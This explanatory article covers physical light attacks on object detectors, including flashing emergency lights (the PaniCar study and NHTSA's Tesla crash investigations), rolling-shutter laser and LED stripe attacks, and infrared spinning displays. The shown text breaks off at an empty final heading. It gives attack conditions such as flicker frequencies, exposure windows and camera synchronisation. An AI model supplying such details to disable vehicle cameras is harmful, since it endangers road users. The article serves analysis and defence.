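# Robustness of object detectors to flashing lights, lasers and other physical light attacks

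## What does an object detector do, and where can light interfere?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box that marks where the object is, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network supports the detection. Driver assistance systems (in-car software that warns the driver, steers or brakes) run detectors on video from a camera behind the windscreen. Drones, robots and security cameras run them too.

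Object detectors learn from photographs that mostly show scenes in ordinary light. Strobes, projectors, lasers and ambulance roof lamps can all produce images unlike these, and a detector may then miss a real object or report one that does not exist. A change of light in the real world that makes a detector err, without anyone editing the image file, is usually called a physical light attack. The word "attack" is a little misleading because the change may be accidental.

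### One frame, from the scene to the brakes

Suppose a car with a driver assistance system approaches a parked car at night, and the parked car has a flashing lamp on its roof. The system's camera receives light directly from the flashing lamp, as well as light from headlamps and street lamps that reflects off the parked car. Anyone who shines another light on the parked car changes the colours that reach the camera, and can add edges and shapes that are not in the car's paintwork.

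The light then passes through the lens. An ideal lens would send all the light from the lamp to one bright patch on the sensor. In a real lens, according to *DoubleStar* (2021), a study of light attacks on obstacle avoidance, a small part of the light first reflects several times inside the lens system and lands elsewhere on the sensor, producing streaks, haze and spots called flare. Flare is too faint to notice in normal light, but a strong source can wash out the whole image, and anti-reflection coatings help only partly. Fingerprints, dust and wear on a driving camera's lens can make flare worse by acting as a grating, which adds streaks to images at night, as documented in *Flare7K* (2022), a dataset of night-time flare. Flare can make a detector miss real objects and report false ones. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources* (2023),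 the detector YOLOv5 missed a chair and a motorcycle behind a streak, and labelled reflected flare as a car and a traffic light. These are single example images, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

The camera's sensor collects light for a set exposure time and converts it into a grid of numbers, the raw image. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detection on raw images, stresses that these numbers rise in proportion to the incoming light. This holds only until a pixel reaches its maximum value. The pixel is then saturated, and detail in that part of the scene is lost. The colour channels can saturate at different light levels, so strong light can distort an object's colours before it erases its shape. In one of the study's example scenes, the red channel still outlined objects in bright areas where the green channel was close to saturation.

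Each exposure lasts a limited time, so a flashing lamp may be on during one frame and off during the next. Many cameras also expose the rows of an image one after another (a rolling shutter) or merge several successive exposures into one frame (temporal high dynamic range imaging, or temporal HDR), so a flash can reach only some of the rows or exposures that make up a frame.

The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw image into an ordinary picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes how a conventional ISP subtracts the sensor's dark offset, replaces dead pixels, works out full colour for each pixel from a mosaic of single-colour readings, reduces noise, corrects the colours, and compresses the range of brightness to what a display can show. Engineers chose these steps to please human viewers. Wang and colleagues note that noise reduction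 can also remove fine structure, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. A parked car under its own flashing lamp is both dark and next to an overexposed area. An ISP can also produce a darker picture when light is added, as Domeke, Kühr and colleagues showed in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) by aiming pulsed light at a home security camera. Many manufacturers keep their ISP designs secret, so outsiders often cannot predict whether added light will brighten or darken a given camera's picture.

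The detector receives its input only at this point. Three types of detector are common. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet, are fast because they predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify and refine each one. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on detector security, describes them as more accurate but more computationally demanding. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, predict all objects at once, without the preset template boxes and duplicate-removal step of earlier designs. Early transformer detectors needed a lot of computation, but *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists several recent ones that run in real time. Much of the evidence on how light affects detectors predates the spread of transformer models. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of emergency vehicle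 lights, tested YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, but no transformer detector.

After the detector runs, the software discards every detection whose confidence falls below a fixed detection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the parked car scores 0.9 in a frame where the lamp is dark and 0.3 in the next frame, where the lamp is lit. The network may have drawn much the same box around the car both times, but in the second frame the rest of the system receives a list with no car on it. A threshold of 0.2 would keep the car, but it would also let through more weak false detections, such as patches of flare.

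The two scores usually aren't probabilities. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) notes that most detectors are poorly calibrated, so detections with a score of 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten. The effect of a fall in confidence depends on the threshold for keeping a detection. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the detector still reports the car at a threshold of 0.5 but misses it at 0.7.

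In some driver assistance systems, a tracker links detections from successive frames into paths, which the planning software uses to decide whether to brake. The three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried did not make up for the detections that Faster R-CNN lost under flashing lights, although one might hope that a tracker could bridge a frame or two in which the detector misses a car. Tracking may also prolong a false detection. The vehicle model in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), includes the rule that tracking can turn an error in some frames into a continuous one.

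The same survey warns readers of attack papers that an error in one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle. A missed car leads to a collision only if the error lasts, the object is close, and no radar or lidar (a laser range sensor) overrides the camera. A phantom car leads to needless braking under similar conditions. However, Feldman and colleagues observe that new semi-autonomous cars increasingly rely on cameras without radar or ultrasonic sensors, so not every car has the protection of other sensors.

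### How researchers score a detector

Researchers must decide how closely a predicted box has to match the true box for a detection to count as correct. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector predicts a box of the same size but shifted 25 pixels to the right. The boxes share 75 × 60 = 4,500 pixels and together cover 125 × 60 = 7,500, so the IoU is 0.6. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark would count this detection as correct because its threshold is 0.5. The COCO benchmark uses ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box passes three of them.

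Mean average precision (mAP) builds on that test. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the procedure for COCO. The evaluator ranks all detections of a class by confidence and matches them to true objects in that order. At each step down the list, it computes precision, the share of detections so far that are right, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. It averages precision over the levels of recall to get the average precision for that class, then averages over classes and IoU levels to get mAP.

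Because mAP uses confidence scores only to rank detections, it may not reflect the failure in the parked car example. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), which proposes a rival metric, argues more generally that average precision is insensitive to the scores themselves and does not indicate which threshold to use. If a lamp halved every score in a test set, the ranking and mAP would stay the same, but a car that had scored 0.9 would score 0.45 and drop out at a threshold of 0.5. Real lamps affect some frames more than others, so mAP will normally fall somewhat, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to how many cars a deployed system would miss. mAP also doesn't depend on the order of frames. Ten missed frames in a row lower it as much as ten scattered over a minute, though the first case is far worse for a planner that has to brake.

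Studies of attacks more often give an attack success rate, the share of trials or frames in which the attack causes the intended error. This rate means little without a definition of success. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a paper on traffic-light detectors, describes an earlier attack that counted as successful if the detection vanished, the box did not overlap the true one, or the colour was wrong. A single percentage then combines failures with quite different consequences on the road. The rate also depends on whether successes are counted by frame or by clip. If the parked car's score drops below the threshold in 12 of 30 frames, the success rate is 40% by frame, but 100% by clip if one failed frame is enough for the clip to count. A fair comparison also needs the miss rate with the lamp off.

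### Detectors and classifiers

An image classifier has an easier job than an object detector. It gives one label to a whole image, which in road applications is typically a traffic sign that an earlier step has found and cropped. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier's output as a single class and a detector's as the coordinates of a box, a confidence score and a category. A detector therefore has to locate objects as well as name them. It can also fail by returning nothing, whereas an ordinary classifier always picks some label.

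Results therefore do not automatically carry over between classifiers and detectors. A pattern of light that makes a classifier read a cropped stop sign as a speed limit sign may not affect whether a detector finds the sign in a full street scene. Conversely, a classifier test has no equivalent of light that pushes a car below the detection threshold. Much of the published work on light concerns classifiers. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses an infrared display against traffic sign classification, and *CAPAA* (2025) projects patterns to mislead several image classifiers at once. *Fool the Stoplight* reports that one laser attack on traffic lights was studied only for its effect on classifying the light's state. Success rates from such work should always be labelled as classifier results, and are at most a reason to run the same test on a detector.

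### Accidents, attackers and what they know

Feldman and colleagues describe the same flashing lamp in two situations. In the accidental one, a distracted driver approaches an emergency vehicle standing in the car's path in the dark. In the deliberate one, somebody sets up emergency lights to disturb passing cars. Everyday LED lamps also flicker, and Domeke and colleagues cite earlier imaging research in which that flicker interfered with temporal HDR. The optics are the same whether or not anyone means harm, but an attacker can choose the conditions. Ordinary traffic has a fairly stable mix of lamps, distances and weather, which a manufacturer can sample and test. An attacker looks for the worst case, and can look again after the manufacturer has installed a defence.

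How well an attacker can search for an effective attack depends on what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can calculate which changes to the image would raise its error most. A black-box attacker has neither. They must query the system and watch its outputs, or build a substitute network, attack that, and hope the result transfers. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies on attacks against autonomous vehicles, adds a gray-box attacker, who might know the architecture but not the weights. Attacks developed on one network don't transfer reliably to another. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that altered images computed on one version of DETR worked well against other versions, but only to a limited extent against Faster R-CNN. They edited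 image files, which is easier than altering an image with physical light.

In a light attack, knowledge of the camera matters as well as knowledge of the detector. An attacker with full access to the network may still not know when the shutter opens or what the ISP does with a bright flash. The attacker in *Lights, Camera, Attack* knows nothing about the detector and does not need to know the exact exposure schedule, but does need a line of sight, enough light, and pulses that fall unevenly across the exposures. An attacker in the street also cannot set pixel values directly, because the camera captures the scene anew. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists illumination, weather, distance, viewing angle and sensor quality among the things that can weaken a pattern before it reaches the detector. Physical tests are therefore valuable, but they are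 scarce. According to Khan and colleagues, most of the studies they reviewed used only recorded datasets or simulators.

### Three routes for light

Light can cause a detection error by falling onto the object, by entering the lens, or by exploiting the timing of the exposure.

Shining light on an object, for example with a projector or a laser, changes how the object looks. The camera accurately records the altered scene, so any defense has to come from the detector or from other sensors. The attacker has to keep the pattern on the target as an approaching car's viewpoint changes, and the pattern has to be bright enough to show up in daylight. In their 2022 survey, Wang, Yao and colleagues name ambient light as the main practical weakness of optical attacks.

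Light that shines directly into the lens degrades the image through flare, saturation and shifted colours, but does not change the object itself. Emergency lamps interfere mainly in this way. Better optics can help. Software that removes flare, or training the detector on such images, can also help if the image still contains some trace of the object.

Attacks on exposure timing depend on both when the light arrives and how much of it there is. In the security-camera example from Domeke and colleagues, steady light and flashes at random frequencies brightened the picture, while the pulsed attack darkened it. The routes can overlap, since a flashing lamp may cause flare in any camera and also disrupt how a camera with temporal HDR merges exposures. Infrared light, which some cameras register and people do not see, can interfere by the same routes. The stage at which the damage occurs limits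 how much retraining can help a defender, because a detector can learn to recognise a car through coloured haze but not from pixels that recorded no trace of it.

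## What do flashing emergency lights do to a detector?

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, had 16 documented crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles stopped on or beside American highways. Feldman and colleagues began the PaniCar study in response to these crashes. They measured how flashing lights affect object detectors but do not know whether the lights caused the crashes.

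### The Tesla crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in August 2021. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes, which injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes with emergency vehicle lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or road cones.

By June 2022 the count had risen to 16 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) added six and removed one, in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on. Many accounts refer to 16 emergency vehicles, which is slightly inaccurate because some of the added crashes involved trucks that carry a crash cushion to shield road workers. Investigators were looking for crashes at emergency scenes, where flashing lights are normal, so the lights would be present in nearly every case whether or not they contributed.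 Determining whether lights raise the risk would require knowing how often the same cars hit stopped vehicles without them, and the agency's published summaries don't include that comparison.

Forward collision warnings went off immediately before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, so some part of the car's software usually did register an obstacle, but too late. The camera could have kept losing the parked vehicle under its flashing lights, or the system could have been slow to react to stationary vehicles in general. The summaries do not record which sensor triggered the warnings.

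NHTSA's own explanation focused on the drivers. In crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the collision. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes of all kinds. It concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it could do. Tesla had already recalled the software in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings to drivers, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate.

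Neither this summary nor the longer account in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) names flashing lights as a cause. The longer account includes the emergency-scene crashes in a group of 211 frontal collisions, and says that such crashes are often severe when an inattentive driver meets a situation that Autopilot can't detect or respond to. Inattention explains why the driver did not brake, but not why the car needed the driver to brake. Flashing lights are one of several possible reasons.

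While the investigation was under way, Tesla sent out an update in September 2021 that was meant to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In a letter the following month, NHTSA asked Tesla what had prompted the update. The update is weak evidence that Tesla had found a problem like PaniCar, because slowing down for flashing lights is useful whether or not they make the vehicle beneath them harder to detect.

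Feldman, Shams and colleagues answered "We do not know" on a web page about the first version of their study, both to whether the effect could explain the crashes and to why the cars' radar had missed the emergency vehicles. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, described a hunch in a WIRED article reposted as Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*. He reasoned that the type of vehicle could not be the cause, because ambulances, police cars and fire engines differ in shape and size, which left the lights. This overlooks other things the vehicles have in common, such as standing still where traffic normally moves fast, often at night and often with cones and people around them.

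NHTSA told WIRED that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when emergency lights were flashing in the vehicle's path. In a July 2026 letter to robotaxi operators, the agency also complained of failures to respond to flashing lights, as Stumpf reported in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*. Both statements confirm that failures happen at such scenes, but in neither did NHTSA say that the lights cause them. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) describes another NHTSA investigation, but it concerns nine Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, so it is not evidence for or against an effect of flashing lights.

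### Confidence scores under flashing lights

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so they filmed cars fitted with emergency lights and ran public detectors on the footage. They used seven driver assistance cameras: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, one from a system whose maker they do not name, and five dashcams sold with features such as lane departure or collision warnings. The detectors were YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

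In the simplest test, the researchers filmed a white Honda Civic through the Tesla's camera for 30 seconds, with red and blue lights off for the first half and on for the second. With the lights off, the detectors consistently detected the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN at times fell below 0.4. Feldman and colleagues first called this fluctuation EpileptiCar and later renamed it PaniCar.

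In a longer recording from the same camera, SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with the lights on. Any practical threshold would discard a detection with a score of 0.03. The researchers chose the unlit frame at random, but the lit frame comes from a stretch where the score was fluctuating. The lit frame therefore shows how far the score can fall, but not how often it falls that far.

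The effect also appeared with other cameras. When the researchers repeated the recording with all seven cameras and a smartphone, this time using a blue light, SSD's confidence fell below 0.4 in footage from both the driver assistance cameras and the phone. Before the lights came on, the scores were steadier with some cameras than with others. Some of the variation in the less steady recordings may therefore come from the camera or the scene, so the size of the effect in each recording has to be judged against the half filmed with the lights off.

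### How often the detector loses the car

For a planner deciding whether to brake, the share of frames without a detection matters more than the lowest score. Feldman and colleagues measured this share with two sets of lights, one blue and the other red and blue, each with seven flash patterns. They mounted the lights on a car's roof, filmed each of the 14 patterns for 30 seconds with one of the dashcams, and counted the frames in which each detector's score for the car exceeded a given threshold.

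Under the blue lights, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9, which is stricter than most systems would use. But under the red and blue lights, about 20% of frames had scores below 0.4. With a threshold of 0.4 and a camera recording 24 frames a second, the detector would miss the car in roughly five frames each second. If those five frames were consecutive, the gap would last about a fifth of a second, but the percentage does not show whether they were.

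Another of the team's experiments suggests that red light is not the problem in itself. They filmed a car under blue, yellow and red lights in turn, and Faster R-CNN's scores swung widely under all three. The two sets of lights in the dashcam test were different products, which may have differed in brightness, beam and timing as well as colour. The safest conclusion is that some emergency lights cause far more missed frames than others, for reasons the study did not isolate. A carmaker that tested its system with only the blue set might have seen little wrong.

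The three trackers in the study, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, did not steady the scores of Faster R-CNN, which swung as widely with a tracker as without one. This is not very surprising, since trackers work from the detections they receive and have no other view of the scene. The test is also somewhat indirect, because braking depends on whether the tracker keeps following the car while detections are missing, and a plot of confidence scores doesn't show that. The recording was made under a blue light, which was probably not the hardest case. The result is a good reason not to assume that a tracker will solve the problem, though one tuned to tolerate longer gaps between detections might do better.

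### Darkness, distance and camera settings

Feldman and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. For these tests they pointed a Samsung phone, instead of a driver assistance camera, at a grey Ford Fiesta with lights on its roof. The phone was five metres from the car except in the distance test. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN with the lights on.

| Condition | Range tested | Result |
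|---|---|---|
| Ambient light | Daylight to darkness, in ten steps | Lowest score 0.95 at 160,000 lux and 0.59 at 0 lux |
| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Average score best at 10 metres; car missed in the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres |
| Shutter speed | 1/500 to 1/30 of a second | Wider swings at slower speeds |
| ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting) | 300 to 3200 | Narrower swings at higher settings |
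| Frame rate | 24 to 120 frames per second | No change |
| Viewing angle | Five angles | Swings at every angle, but of different sizes |

Darkness made the clearest difference. In daylight the lamps add little to the light the camera already receives from the car, and all four detectors' confidence scores stayed high. At night the lamps may be the brightest thing in the picture. Even so, the lowest Faster R-CNN score in complete darkness was 0.59, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would have kept the car in every frame. The swings in score were much deeper in the Tesla footage, so the same detector can miss a car in one dark recording and detect it in another, depending on the camera, the lights and the vehicle.

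The researchers give two explanations for the distance results. At three metres, the lights saturated much of the image. At 30 metres, the car filled only 0.9% of the frame, and glare from the lights was enough to hide it. Detection was best at 10 metres. All of these distances are short for highway driving. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres in one second, so a driver assistance system has to detect a parked vehicle from much farther away to stop in time. The study has no measurements at those longer distances, where the effect might be stronger because the car looks smaller, or weaker because the lamps also look smaller and deliver less light to the lens.

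The findings on shutter speed and ISO are harder to reconcile. The swings grew with a slower shutter, which collects more light in each frame, but shrank with a higher ISO, which also brightens the picture by amplifying the sensor's signal. If overexposure alone were responsible, both changes should have made the swings larger. A higher ISO may help the detector by brightening the car's dark bodywork while the lamps, already at the maximum value, get no brighter, but a slower shutter should brighten the bodywork too. Feldman and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the phone's own processing may have played a part. Because automatic exposure tends to lengthen the exposure and raise the ISO together in the dark, it is unclear from these tests which setting a carmaker should change.

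Another weakness is that most of these experiments report the range between the highest and lowest score in a recording. A 30-second video at 24 frames per second has 720 frames, and a single bad one can set the lower end of the range. Two recordings could therefore have the same range even if the detector missed one frame in the first and a hundred in the second. The share of frames below a threshold, which the researchers reported for the 14 flash patterns, would have been more informative here.

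### Is a shift in colour the cause?

Feldman and colleagues attribute the PaniCar effect to flare. They argue that flare changes the distribution of colours across the car in the image, and that the detector becomes less confident because the car no longer has its usual colours. They support this in two ways.

The stronger evidence concerns timing. If the lamps cause the swings in a detector's confidence, those swings should match the rhythm of the flashing. The researchers tested this by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies, to the scores from a dashcam recording under blue light. With the lights on, the scores of all four detectors showed a peak at about 1.3 Hz, or one cycle every 0.77 seconds, which was absent with the lights off. The researchers then measured blue emergency lights in a laboratory with a photodiode, a sensor that turns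 light into a voltage, and found a peak at the same frequency. The same peak also appeared in phone recordings of four other cars in white, silver, yellow and red.

The experiment is good evidence that the lamps cause the swings in the scores, because chance fluctuations or a generally poor night image would not produce a peak at the lamps' flash frequency that vanishes when the lamps are off. The frame rate test also fits this explanation, since filming the same lamp more often should not change how far the scores fall.

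The peak is much weaker evidence for flare or colour in particular. The lamps scatter light in the lens, saturate pixels, throw reflections onto the paintwork, and may cause the camera to adjust its exposure, all at 1.3 Hz. Any of these effects could lower the detector's confidence and produce the same peak. The peak also doesn't show how serious the effect is. The researchers found it under the blue light, and Faster R-CNN had little trouble detecting a car under lights of that kind in the test of flash patterns. A small, regular dip in the scores can produce a clean peak even if the detector never misses the car.

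The direct evidence for colour is a comparison of the two SSD frames, the one with a score of 0.98 and the one with 0.03. Feldman and colleagues plotted the distribution of red, green and blue values over the car in each, and the distributions were clearly different. But they would differ between almost any two frames if a strobe lit one of them. These two frames also differ in brightness, contrast and the visibility of the car's edges, any of which might matter more to a detector than its colours. The comparison can't separate these, and with only two frames it can't show that a larger shift in colour goes with a lower score either. (There is a small puzzle in the paper too. It describes the light in this recording as blue, but attributes the change in the distribution to blue and red light.)

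A better test would give the car in the unlit frame the colour distribution of the lit frame, leave its outline and texture unchanged, and run the detector again. If the score collapsed, colour would be the likely cause. If it hardly changed, the cause would be something else in the lit frame, perhaps glare covering the edges. One could also compute the colour shift for every frame in the recording and see how well it predicts the score.

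The limited evidence suggests that hue matters less than the amount of light. Blue, yellow and red lamps all produced wide swings, and the 1.3 Hz peak appeared whatever the colour of the car. This is compatible with the researchers' account if "colour distribution" includes overall brightness, as their term "tonal distribution" seems to allow. In the Ben-Gurion University repost, Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who did not take part in the study, compared the effect to a person being temporarily blinded by emergency lights. On that view, the camera records less of the car, and retraining cannot make up for the missing detail. Existing flare-removal software did not improve the detectors' performance much, which may mean that the software removes flare badly or that flare is only part of the problem.

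### From the recordings to a car on the road

The largest gap between these measurements and real driving is the detector. A carmaker trains its own network, usually on a great deal of footage from its own cameras, which may well include emergency vehicles at night. A public detector trained on COCO probably had few such scenes in its training data. Feldman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to Tesla's software, and Nassi told WIRED that he did not know whether the vulnerability still existed. The later version of the study used a real Tesla camera, which narrows the gap a little because the footage has the flare and noise of a camera in use on the road. It does not show what Tesla's own network would have detected in the same frames.

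The five dashcams raise a similar problem. Their makers advertise collision warnings for most of them, but the researchers used them only to record video, then ran other software on the footage. The study therefore found that footage from seven commercial cameras can disrupt four public detectors, not that seven commercial products fail near emergency vehicles.

The study also tested only cameras, whereas Tesla's cars combined camera data with radar and ultrasonic readings, as Feldman and colleagues point out on their web page. In principle, a parked fire engine's lights don't affect its radar echo, so if the radar in those cars failed to prevent the crashes, it failed for some other reason. That reason might partly explain the crashes even if the camera was also performing poorly. The makers' responses have not clarified the cause. Tesla thanked the researchers for reporting their findings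 but replied that adversarial modifications to the environment fell outside its reward scheme for reporting security flaws, though that category seems a poor fit for a police car with its lights on.

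## How can pulsed light exploit the timing of a camera?

The emergency lights that Feldman and colleagues measured flashed about 1.3 times a second. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 23 frames during each cycle, so the lamp is on in some whole frames and off in others. A light that pulses hundreds of times a second goes through several cycles while the camera takes a single frame. It looks steady to a person, but in a camera with a rolling shutter or temporal HDR, parts of the same frame can record quite different amounts of its light.

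### How a rolling shutter turns flicker into stripes

In a rolling-shutter sensor, each row begins its exposure slightly later than the row above it. This delay is the row time. Suppose a light flickers f times a second, so that each cycle of bright and dark lasts 1/f seconds. Two rows receive the same amount of this light if one begins its exposure exactly one cycle after the other. During that cycle the shutter moves down the image by 1/f divided by the row time, so the height of one bright-dark cycle is:

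rows per cycle = 1 / (f × row time)

A sensor that reads 1,080 rows in 30 milliseconds (ms) takes about 0.028 ms per row. Under a 500 Hz light, each cycle lasts 2 ms and covers about 72 rows, so the picture contains 15 cycles. If the light is on for half of each cycle, a distant pedestrian 30 rows tall might fall entirely within one bright stripe, while a car 200 rows tall would span almost three cycles.

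The formula gives the spacing of the stripes. Their strength depends on the exposure time. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, express the flickering light that reaches row y as an average over that row's exposure:

g(y) = (1/tₑ) × ∫ L(t) dt, taken from t_y to t_y + tₑ

Here t_y is the moment the row begins its exposure, tₑ is the exposure time and L(t) is the brightness of the light. The 500 Hz light is alternately on for 1 ms and off for 1 ms. With an exposure of 0.1 ms, some rows are lit for their whole exposure and others not at all, so the stripes are strong. With an exposure of 3 ms, every row receives between 1 and 2 ms of light. At 11 ms, every row receives between 5 and 6 ms, so the stripes are faint.

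The stripes disappear when the exposure lasts exactly 2 ms, because every row then captures one full cycle of the flashing light, which contains 1 ms of light wherever in the cycle the exposure begins. The same is true at 4 ms, 6 ms or any other whole number of cycles. Matching the exposure to the cycle works against lamps whose frequency is known, but an attacker can pick another frequency. In daylight, the exposure is usually too short for this method anyway. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) reports that one surveillance camera used an exposure of about 0.2 ms on a cloudy day and 0.03 ms on a sunny one.

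### Attacks that use the stripes

Sayles and colleagues used these stripes to attack an image classifier. They lit objects with coloured LEDs and computed a flicker pattern whose stripes would push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. The classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume, and the attack produced the chosen label in up to 84% of trials. It worked best with exposures shorter than 1/750 of a second, as expected from the averaging formula. But the scene held a single object, the attackers controlled the lighting, and the classifier did not have to locate the object.

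Köhler and colleagues moved on to object detectors and cluttered scenes. They pointed a pulsed laser directly at the camera, so they did not need to control the scene's lighting. They first tested eight cameras on a printed picture of a busy junction. Stripes appeared in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras, which ranged from cheap home cameras to an iPhone 7. The eighth camera had a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, and its images showed no stripes.

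The main experiment used laser stripes recorded through a surveillance camera in near darkness and overlaid on frames from 75 driving and surveillance videos, which gave about 7 million altered frames. SSD and Faster R-CNN processed the frames with and without the stripes. An object counted as hidden if no box in the striped frame overlapped its original box with an IoU above 0.5. At the exposure of a cloudy day, the strongest stripes hid up to 90% of objects from SSD and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives 75%. At the shorter exposure of a sunny day, the sensor absorbed less of the laser light and fewer objects were hidden.

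These percentages compare the detectors' output on striped frames with their output on clean frames, which may already have included mistakes. The overlay also leaves out any camera response to the laser, such as a shorter exposure, and both detectors are now old. The physical test establishes that the stripes appear in real images, while the overlay test gives a rough idea of how much they impaired two detectors of that period.

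Köhler and colleagues then fed striped frames to a simulated self-driving car. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the car hit them in 5% of runs without stripes. With stripes, it hit them in 67% of runs using SSD and 47% using Faster R-CNN. When a cyclist crossed, the car with striped frames hit them in 65% of runs using SSD and 97% using Faster R-CNN. So the detector that lost fewer objects in the frame-by-frame test was not consistently safer. The simulated car used its lidar only to work out its own position, so nothing could correct the camera-based detections.

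The proposed defence is a small extra branch on the detector's first layer that recognises striped frames. It classified at least 98.8% of 3,560 test frames correctly and added almost no computing time. It raised between 0 and 11 false alarms, depending on the network. Eleven is not negligible, because a camera produces 3,560 frames in two minutes. All the stripes used in training and testing came from one camera model. The branch can warn the rest of the system that the camera is unreliable, but it can't recover hidden objects. The warning is still useful, because simple checks for sudden changes in the image caught almost all blinding attacks but missed most of the faint striped ones.

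In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit a traffic sign with flickering LEDs that looked like ordinary lighting to passers-by. Their main addition to earlier work was keeping the stripes stable in the camera's image. If the flicker is not synchronized with the camera, the stripes roll across the sign from frame to frame and the classifier's output keeps changing, which a car could easily flag as a fault. Guo and colleagues therefore tracked the approaching car and adjusted the flicker to its position. In one version, they also clipped a sensor to the camera's power cable to detect when each frame began, which requires access to the victim's car.

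In the best runs on a real road, with the car moving at about 10 km/h, the version without the clipped-on sensor made the sign classifier give the same wrong reading in 94% of frames, and the version with it produced the attackers' chosen reading in 97%. On average, when the attackers knew the classifier's internals, the first version caused a misreading in 81.5% of frames, but only about half of all frames gave the same wrong reading. The YOLO detector that located the sign was barely affected, and its boxes still matched the true ones with an IoU of about 0.94. This doesn't contradict the laser results, because the LEDs striped only the sign and the attackers had tuned the pattern against the classifier. It is not known whether stripes tuned against the detector would hide the sign.

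Both kinds of stripe attack depend heavily on the weather and the time of day. A single pulse touches roughly (exposure time + pulse length) / row time rows. On the 1,080-row sensor above, a 0.1 ms pulse touches about 11 rows when the exposure is 0.2 ms, but more than 360 rows when it is 10 ms. Fine stripes are therefore impossible in dim light, where cameras need longer exposures. Guo and colleagues found that their targeted attack failed completely at an exposure of 1/250 of a second. It also weakened in strong ambient light, which overpowered the LEDs. Striping a sign therefore requires light brighter than dusk but weaker than direct sunshine, which is common in daytime driving.

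A global shutter prevents the stripes, though a bright enough light can still blind the camera. Guo and colleagues also suggest exposing the rows in a shuffled order, which would scatter an attacker's carefully designed pattern across the image. Either change requires different camera hardware, which carmakers would have to pay for.

### Infrared displays that need a long exposure

Long exposures protect against fine stripes, but they make a camera vulnerable to persistence-of-vision displays, which are spinning blades fitted with LEDs. The eye blends the blade's successive positions into one picture, and so does a camera if its exposure lasts for at least one rotation. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* uses near-infrared LEDs, so people see a traffic sign behind a nearly transparent blade, while a camera without an infrared filter records a reddish or purple pattern on top of the sign. The blade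 would have to spin 5,000 times a second to complete a rotation within the 0.2 ms exposure of a cloudy day, so the attack is practical only in low light.

With the largest display, one of the two sign classifiers tested misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. Both classifiers misread a 30 km/h sign less often from close up, in at most 17% of frames at 5 metres compared with more than three-quarters at 10 metres. A car might therefore read the 30 km/h sign correctly only when it is close, with little time left to react.

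In a night test under car headlights, most combinations of sign, pattern and distance still fooled the classifiers. Against one classifier, however, a two-sector pattern on the stop sign succeeded in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres, because the exposure was too short to capture the pattern properly. With the LEDs off and the blade still spinning, both classifiers read every sign correctly in this test. An infrared filter in front of the sensor is the obvious defence, but it doesn't suit driver assistance cameras that rely on infrared to see at night.

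### How one pulse makes two exposures disagree

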